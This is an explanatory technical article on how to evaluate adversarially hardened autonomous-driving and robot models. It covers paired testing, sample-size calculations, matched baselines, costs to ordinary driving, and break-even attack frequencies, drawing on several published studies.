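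Some driving studies already train with several seeds and evaluate each trained network more than once. *Common Mistakes in Benchmarking Autonomous Driving*, a guide from researchers who develop CARLA agents, recommends at least three evaluations and notes that the researchers needed three training seeds with three evaluations each on one benchmark. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses three seeds and evaluates each nine times. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) runs 60 episodes per town with each trained network, but treats the training seed, not the episode, as the independent unit.

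In NAVSIM, the same network always gets the same score, so random variation comes only from training. *CLOVER* (2026) reports that its NAVSIM score varied by less than 0.1 points across three training seeds. Scores are less stable in CARLA, where the traffic reacts to the car.

### Running both models under the same conditions

Both models should drive the same routes with the same traffic seeds (the numbers that control the simulator's random traffic) and the same starting positions and speeds. Otherwise, one may get easier traffic. Such differences in test conditions can have a large effect. In *DriveDNA* (2026), a benchmark for identifying driving styles, a model seemed to improve the log-likelihood by 1.16 when one seed controlled both the training and the choice of test drives, but by only 0.07 when the test drives were fixed.

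Matched conditions also make the comparison more precise. If both models' scores have standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$ across conditions, the difference between them has variance

$$2\sigma^2(1-\rho).$$

With a correlation of 0.7, a paired test needs only 30% as many runs as an unpaired one for the same precision.

The same holds for failures. Suppose both models drive under 200 matched conditions:

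| | Hardened model fails | Hardened model succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline fails | 8 | 12 |
| Baseline succeeds | 2 | 178 |

The baseline fails in 10% of runs and the hardened model in 5%. Only the 14 conditions in which exactly one model fails provide evidence of a difference between them. These split 12 to 2, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time if the models were equally good. Ignoring the pairing would raise the probability of such a large gap to about 6%, which most researchers would consider inconclusive.

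Bulat and colleagues found that a fixed traffic seed doesn't reproduce a run even with the same agent, so they treat each run as a separate random draw. When the two models drive differently, the traffic around their cars diverges as well. Pairing runs mainly removes differences in the difficulty of the route and starting situation, so each model still needs several runs under each condition.

The models should be tested under the same conditions, but with attacks optimized for each one. Geng, Du and colleagues (2025) do this with hostile traffic in *Driving in Corner Case*. They replay a recorded traffic scene and note the path of the model under test, then replay the scene with one vehicle on a path chosen to interfere with that model.

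### How many runs are enough

Suppose a hardened model completes 200 independent runs without a crash. If its true crash rate per run is $p$, the probability of that result is $(1-p)^{200}$. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-p)^{200}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/200}\approx 1.5\%.$$

A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of runs, so ruling out a crash rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 crash-free runs.

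The hourly crash rate implied by 1.5% depends on how long each run lasts. If runs last 10 seconds and the risk is constant, 200 crash-free runs are still consistent with up to 5.4 crashes per hour of driving under attack. With 60-second runs, the limit is 0.9 per hour.

Comparing two models that do crash takes more runs. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be their true failure rates. For a test at the usual 5% significance level to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference (its power), each model needs about

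$$n=(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

runs. For rates of 5% and 10%, that is 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 runs per model. Rates of 20% and 40% would need only about 80, so a small test can detect a dramatic benefit from hardening but not a modest one. Amini and colleagues' Transfuser runs took 12 minutes each on average, and at that speed 860 runs would keep one computer busy for a week.

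Pairing can reduce the number of runs needed. If exactly one model fails in 7% of matched conditions, as in the example above, about 210 pairs are enough to distinguish a 5% failure rate from a 10% one.

These calculations assume independent runs. Running 43 routes ten times each also gives 430 runs, but if the baseline always fails at a bend on one route, its ten failures there add little information beyond the first. When comparing two models with a fixed number of runs, adding routes is therefore generally better than repeating the same ones. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend at least 30 scenarios with ten runs each, but their recommendation is for checking how much a simulator's results vary, which requires repeated runs.

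## Matching the baseline and counting the cost in ordinary driving

Enough runs can establish that one model drives better than another, but not why. If the hardened model also had a larger network or more training data, hardening might have nothing to do with the difference. To isolate its effect, the two models need the same architecture, data, starting weights, amount of training and tuning effort, and the developer has to choose the final version of each by the same rule. (Each also needs several training seeds.)

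Starting weights matter because developers often harden a finished model by training it further. When Deng and colleagues did this, clean error fell slightly on two of their networks, but the extra training alone might explain the drop. Giving the baseline the same extra training without the attacks controls for this.

*Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara, 2026) compares a hardened network with a matched control. The network works out where a photograph was taken by finding the most similar image in a database. The control, called a clean twin, had the same data, trainable layers and schedule as the hardened network. On one set of street images, the hardened network lost 9.4 percentage points of clean accuracy and the twin lost 2.8. On a set with seasonal changes, the losses were 17.0 and 6.5 points. About a third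 of the hardened network's loss therefore came from the extra training.

The amount of training is harder to match. A weight update against a ten-step attack needs about 11 times the computation of an ordinary one, so the two models can't have both the same number of updates and the same total computation. A reasonable compromise is to train each model until its own validation score stops improving, and to report the updates and computation each one used.

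A new method tends to get more tuning than its baseline, because it has more settings to try and a more motivated person trying them, and this difference is easy to overlook. Kira and colleagues compared their method with plain adversarial training and tried the same two learning rates for both, but they searched further settings only for their own method.

The rule for choosing the final checkpoint (a saved version of the network) can reverse a result. Kira and colleagues' method adds an anchor, a penalty for moving the output on an attacked image away from the original network's output on the clean one. They compared it with plain adversarial training under two rules. One accepts only checkpoints within five points of the original network's clean accuracy on validation images, and the other takes the most robust checkpoint whatever its clean accuracy. The figures are average accuracies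 on four test sets:

| Rule | Method | Clean | Attack of 2 grey levels | Attack of 4 grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within five points | Plain | 84.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Within five points | Anchored | 71.9% | 46.1% | 22.8% |
| Most robust | Plain | 61.7% | 46.4% | 32.0% |
| Most robust | Anchored | 71.9% | 46.1% | 22.8% |

Under the five-point rule, plain adversarial training never produced an acceptable checkpoint, so the rule returned the original network, which has no robustness. Without the limit, plain training produced the more robust network against the larger attack. Kira and colleagues fixed the five-point limit before any experiment, which makes it credible. However, the anchored network exceeded the limit on new images, losing 12.3 points on the test sets.

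### Noise and augmentation as controls

Adversarial training exposes the network to altered images and also selects the worst alterations the attack could find. A baseline trained on random noise of the same size separates these two effects. If it drives as well under attack as the hardened model, the search for perturbations didn't help. Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifiers gained almost nothing from training on noise, so the baseline is unlikely to match the hardened model under a gradient attack, but it is quite possible that it will in a test with ordinary sensor noise.

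Noise is useful in testing as well as in training. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) added random noise of size 0.05 to the inputs of two hardened driving policies. The newer policy's actions never changed by more than 0.15, but those of an earlier one, DARRL, sometimes changed by more than 0.2, so its resistance to attacks had not fully carried over to noise.

Another useful control is a baseline trained with ordinary image augmentation, such as blurring and darkening. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GWMDriveVLA*, trained a planner on equal shares of clean, blurred and darkened images. This reduced the average drop in NAVSIM's 100-point planning score under blur and darkness from 2.20 points to 0.38, and the score on clean images stayed the same. The benefit extended to motion blur but hardly at all to compression or noise.

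Fu and colleagues ran no adversarial attacks, and an augmented planner may be as easy to attack as any other. But some developers harden models in the hope that they will cope better with dirty lenses and bad light. For that purpose, hardening should outperform augmentation, which did not make ordinary driving worse.

They also checked whether extra training alone could explain their results. They trained four versions of one planner for three more passes through the data, with the vision-language part either frozen or adjustable and the images either clean or augmented. Adjusting that part reduced the loss under severe blur and darkness by 0.66 points when the images were augmented and increased it by 0.33 points when they were clean. The same four-way design would work for hardening, with attacked images in place of augmented ones.

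They also replaced every camera image with uniform grey and measured how far the score fell. This check is worth copying because a planner that hardly uses its camera loses little under any image corruption. A small loss under corruption is therefore a sign of robustness only if the grey images lower the score a lot.

### Three kinds of error and a robot

The case that hardening costs too much in robotics goes back to Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*. They argued that accuracy is a poor guide to how a robot behaves, because it matters how the errors are distributed. Taking an error to be a loss above some threshold, they defined three patterns:

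| Pattern | Definition | Example in driving |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | The loss is above the threshold at one input and below it at every other input nearby | The wheel jerks for one frame |
| Systematic | The loss is above the threshold at every input | The car always steers too far left |
| Conditional | The average loss is above the threshold on one set of inputs and below it on the rest | The car steers badly only in tunnels |

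The driving examples are not from the paper, which also generalizes adversarial training. Its version requires the right output throughout chosen sets of inputs $D_j$, each with a required output $z_j$:

$$\min_\theta\left[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\max_{\tilde x\in D_j}L\big(f_\theta(\tilde x),z_j\big)\right].$$

If each set contains all the small perturbations of one training image, the second term is the usual adversarial loss. But a set can also describe a rule, such as "never drive forward when something is close ahead". Lechner, Hasani and colleagues prove that the average loss of a network trained this way is at least as high outside the sets as inside them, and argue that the added errors are concentrated near the sets' edges. The proof assumes that training has already pushed the worst loss inside the sets below the overall training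 loss. Because this assumption nearly implies the conclusion, the robot tests are stronger evidence than the proof.

The robot follows a person at a distance of about a metre. One network recognizes hand gestures that switch the following on and off, and another turns laser scans into movements. The team hardened the gesture network with FGSM at budgets of 1 and 2 grey levels. They trained the laser network, with certified bounds, never to drive forward when an object is within 20 centimetres, at three levels of strictness. Each version then went through seven scenarios, without attacks:

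| Network | Training | Clean validation accuracy | Result in seven scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gesture | Standard | 98.4% | 2 misread gestures |
| Gesture | Budget 1 | 92.8% | 2 misread gestures |
| Gesture | Budget 2 | 71.9% | 18 misread gestures |
| Laser | Standard | 84.7% | 7 completed |
| Laser | Level 1 | 76.8% | 5 completed |
| Laser | Level 2 | 73.4% | 4 completed |
| Laser | Level 3 | 53.2% | 0 completed |

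The misread gestures at budget 2 occurred in all seven scenarios, which the team took as a sign of transient errors. The laser networks at levels 1 and 2 failed only while driving forward, in situations close to those the rule covers, so the team classed those errors as conditional. The standard laser network completed every scenario, but an attack could make it drive forward with a large object 10 centimetres ahead, whereas the certified networks were immune to this.

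The laser result is fairly convincing because performance declined steadily from level to level, and seven failures in seven scenarios could not be chance, though two easily could. The gesture result is weaker evidence than it looks. The team adjusted only the last few layers of a pretrained network, and at budget 2 the network classified 32.5% of the attacked training images correctly, while answering "idle" every time would have scored about 45%. That network became much worse at reading ordinary gestures without becoming robust, so its results don't show how much ordinary accuracy a robust network would lose.

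### Four hundred drives per model

In a follow-up first posted in 2022 and revised in 2023, Lechner, Amini and colleagues asked whether newer methods had changed the earlier findings. For the driving task, they trained networks to predict the road's curvature from camera images recorded in summer and winter. They used training budgets from 0 (standard training) to 8 grey levels and gave every network 900,000 updates. They tested each combination of model and budget on 400 drives in a closed-loop simulator, 200 in summer and winter conditions and 200 in autumn and at night. They counted leaving the road as a crash.

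Most of the standard models completed all 200 summer and winter drives without a crash. No model trained at the larger budgets could drive safely. Autumn and night were harder, especially autumn, and none of the hardened models could handle them. The standard models drove best across all four conditions.

Kira and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a different task. Their anchored networks lost about 2 points of clean accuracy on the easiest test set, but between 17 and 24 points on the two sets least like the training images. A hardened driving model that looks fine on familiar roads should therefore also be tested without attacks in weather and places missing from its training data.

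Lechner and colleagues describe no attack during any of the 400 drives, so the drives measure hardening's effect on ordinary driving but not its protection against attacks. Every standard model might have left the road within seconds under a PGD attack. The study's conclusion that hardening's drawbacks outweigh its benefits therefore has to rest on its other tasks.

### Larger networks and larger baselines

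Results from the same study suggest that hardening can be made less harmful to ordinary driving. At large training budgets, the networks that crashed least were an enlarged one, with 7.7 million parameters against the original's 440,000, and a vision transformer with 2.0 million, which processes the image as a sequence of patches. Stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) improved driving only at small budgets, and a smoother activation function made it worse.

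In theory, a network needs more parameters to fit its training data smoothly, meaning that small input changes don't cause large output changes. Fitting $n$ training examples takes about $n$ parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about $nd$, where $d$ is the number of input values. Each driving image has 23,040 values, so by this estimate the 7.7-million-parameter network could smoothly fit only about 334 images. The true requirement is probably much lower, because real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests.

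The clearest gains came in a new version of the gesture task with all layers trainable. Lechner and colleagues combined vision transformers with adversarial weight perturbation, which disturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training. At a training budget of 8, clean accuracy rose from 66.6% for the small transformer to 80.0% for the medium and 88.9% for the large, and accuracy under attack rose from 61.4% to 89.7%. Larger networks did not always do better, however. Among older convolutional networks at a budget of 4, the smallest had a clean accuracy of 68.6%, while the next size up scored 41.5%, almost exactly what it would get by always predicting "idle".

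If hardening needs a larger network, the baseline should be larger too when measuring the effect of hardening, because size can provide robustness by itself. Fu and colleagues found that moving from a 2-billion to an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model reduced the loss under blur by 1.89 points, about as much as augmentation did, with almost no change in the clean score, although the larger model's initial training also differed. Comparing a large hardened model with a small baseline would attribute that gain to hardening.

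A larger baseline can also be a worse one, as in the gesture task:

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Standard | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| Large transformer | Standard | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| Large transformer | Hardened, budget 8 | 88.9% | 89.7% |

The two accuracies come from different sets of images, so accuracy under attack can be higher than clean accuracy. The hardened network's clean accuracy is 3 points higher than that of a baseline of the same size, but 5 points lower than that of the best standard network. Having only about 1,800 training images may have hurt the large standard network's accuracy. Anyone deciding what to install in a car should compare the hardened model with the best standard model that the hardware can run, whatever its size. A study of hardening as a method should train networks of both sizes, with and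 without hardening.

### Newer results for driving

How much hardening worsens ordinary driving also depends on the method. On the planner VAD, the module-wise training of Zhang, Wang and colleagues raised clean error to 1.08 metres, while simpler kinds of adversarial training raised it to between 1.14 and 1.28 metres. Dinashi found that hardening a single network can also help.

*Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) reports hardening a driving policy with no loss of performance when it is not under attack. The policy controls a car's acceleration during a simulated left turn across traffic, using 26 numbers that describe the car and nearby vehicles. In training, the attacker can act in at most 5 of the 30 steps in an episode, because real attacks are infrequent and constant ones would dominate what the policy learns. Another constraint keeps the policy's responses to clean and attacked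 inputs similar.

Without attacks, the hardened policy succeeded in 100% of episodes, and DARRL, which trains under continuous attack, succeeded in 81.67%. Standard policies trained with PPO and SAC, two common reinforcement learning algorithms, succeeded in 100% and 89.17%. Hardening therefore left the success rate in ordinary driving unchanged relative to PPO and raised it by about 11 percentage points relative to SAC. SAC is the better match because the hardened policy is built on it. But the hardening method also changes how training examples are stored and sampled, so the right control would be the whole method with the attacks switched off.

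Other recent papers harden driving policies by training them on hostile traffic instead of perturbed inputs. In *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025), a policy trained with a new scenario generator completed 77% of its route in ordinary recorded traffic, against 67% for one trained with an earlier generator. Collision rates were about equal, at 0.16 and 0.18. *From Attacks to Curricula* reports a 26% lower crash rate than an adversarially trained baseline, with 59% of the training steps. The baseline policies in both papers had also trained on hostile scenarios, so these results rank hardening methods but don't measure how much hardening worsens ordinary driving.

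Training on dangerous traffic situations plausibly does less harm to ordinary driving than training on perturbed images. Any driver should be able to handle a car that cuts in dangerously, and practising this may improve ordinary driving, whereas a policy learns nothing about traffic from a perturbed image. These policies are still far from reliable in ordinary driving. One hardened policy in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) crashed in 18.7% of ordinary recorded scenes, compared with 20.0% to 32.3% of scenes from four adversarial generators.

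### Fine-tuning that forgets

Hardening a finished model by further training risks making it worse at normal driving. In *Effects of Learning-Based Action-Space Attacks on Autonomous Driving Agents*, Wu, Lou and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a driving agent on freeway overtaking episodes in which an attacker altered the steering commands with varying strength. The agent then followed its planned path better under attack, but strayed further from it when there was little or no attack.

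Including more episodes without attacks in training reduces the forgetting. Wu, Zhou and colleagues, in *Susceptibility of Autonomous Driving Agents to Learning-Based Action-Space Attacks*, consider the ratio of episodes with and without attacks crucial but say that adjusting it only eases the problem. Their alternative keeps the original network for normal driving and adds a second one trained on attacks. The two-network agent did better than the fine-tuned one under attack and drove as before when there was no attack. However, it needs a way to detect attacks and switch networks.

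By 2025, Wu, Lou and colleagues had built such a detector. It compares the car's motion with a simple vehicle model and, when the two differ, adds an adversarially trained correction to a conventional steering controller. This reduced deviation from the path by up to 78% under attack. These attacks alter the steering commands, so a vehicle model can reveal them directly. Perturbed images are harder to detect this way because the car still follows its network's commands.

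### When the cost is worth paying

Suppose the two models have these failure rates per drive:

| | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1% | 80% |
| Hardened model | 5% | 30% |

Let $q$ be the share of drives that come under attack. The expected failure rates, in percent, are

$$\text{baseline: } (1-q)+80q,\qquad \text{hardened: } 5(1-q)+30q.$$

They are equal when $4(1-q)=50q$, which gives $q=4/54$, or about 7.4%. Below that share, the baseline has fewer expected failures. If one drive in 1,000 comes under attack, then over 10,000 drives the baseline fails about 108 times and the hardened model about 500 times. In general, if hardening adds $c$ percentage points of clean failures and removes $b$ points of attacked failures, the break-even share is

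$$q^*=\frac{c}{c+b}.$$

The break-even share is sensitive to errors in either measurement. It would fall to 2% if the hardened model's clean failure rate were 2% instead of 5%, and rise to 29% if a stronger attack raised that model's attacked failure rate to 70%. It also depends on severity, falling to 0.8% if a failure under attack is ten times as harmful as an ordinary one.

Lechner and colleagues conclude that the loss of clean accuracy outweighs the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude. Under the formula, that depends on the share of images that are attacked. In their gesture task, hardening the smallest convolutional network at a budget of 4 lowered clean accuracy by 24.9 points and raised accuracy under attack by 74.7, so the break-even share is 25%. The loss is ten times the gain only if about 3% of images are attacked. Replacing the best standard network with the large hardened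 transformer lowers clean accuracy by 5.2 points and raises accuracy under attack by 88.9, which reduces the break-even share to 5.5%. On these figures the newer methods made a substantial difference, although few robots face attacks on that many images.

Counting expected failures assumes that the frequency of attacks can be estimated and doesn't depend on the model. But attackers may target the baseline more often, because an attack that works 80% of the time is more attractive than one that works 30% of the time. If 10% of drives would come under attack with the baseline but only 2% with the hardened model, the expected failure rates are 8.9% and 5.5%, so the hardened model is better. If the share were 2% for both, the baseline would be better, with an expected failure rate of 2.6%.

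A worst-case comparison ignores how often attacks occur and assumes that a capable attacker is always present. It favors the hardened model because that model's failure rate under attack is 30% rather than 80%. The result would be the same if the hardened model also failed in 29% of clean drives, a rate unacceptable to passengers. Standard adversarial training makes the same assumption, since it minimizes the loss as if every image were under attack.

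Still, the worst case deserves some weight. Suppose that attacks affect one drive in 1,000 on average, but that they all come on one day because someone has found a perturbation that works on every car with the same software. The baseline then fails in 80% of that day's drives. The expected number of failures is the same as if the attacks were scattered, but a regulator could reasonably consider that day far worse than the same number of failures spread over three years.

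An agent that switches to the hardened model only when it detects an attack can avoid much of the trade-off. Suppose the detector catches 90% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 10% of clean drives, and that its errors don't depend on how difficult the drive is. The agent then fails in 1.4% of clean drives and 35% of attacked ones, and the share of attacked drives at which it breaks even with the baseline falls from 7.4% to 0.9%. The 90% detection rate has to be measured on attacks designed to evade the detector, because an attacker who stays below its threshold faces the baseline model.
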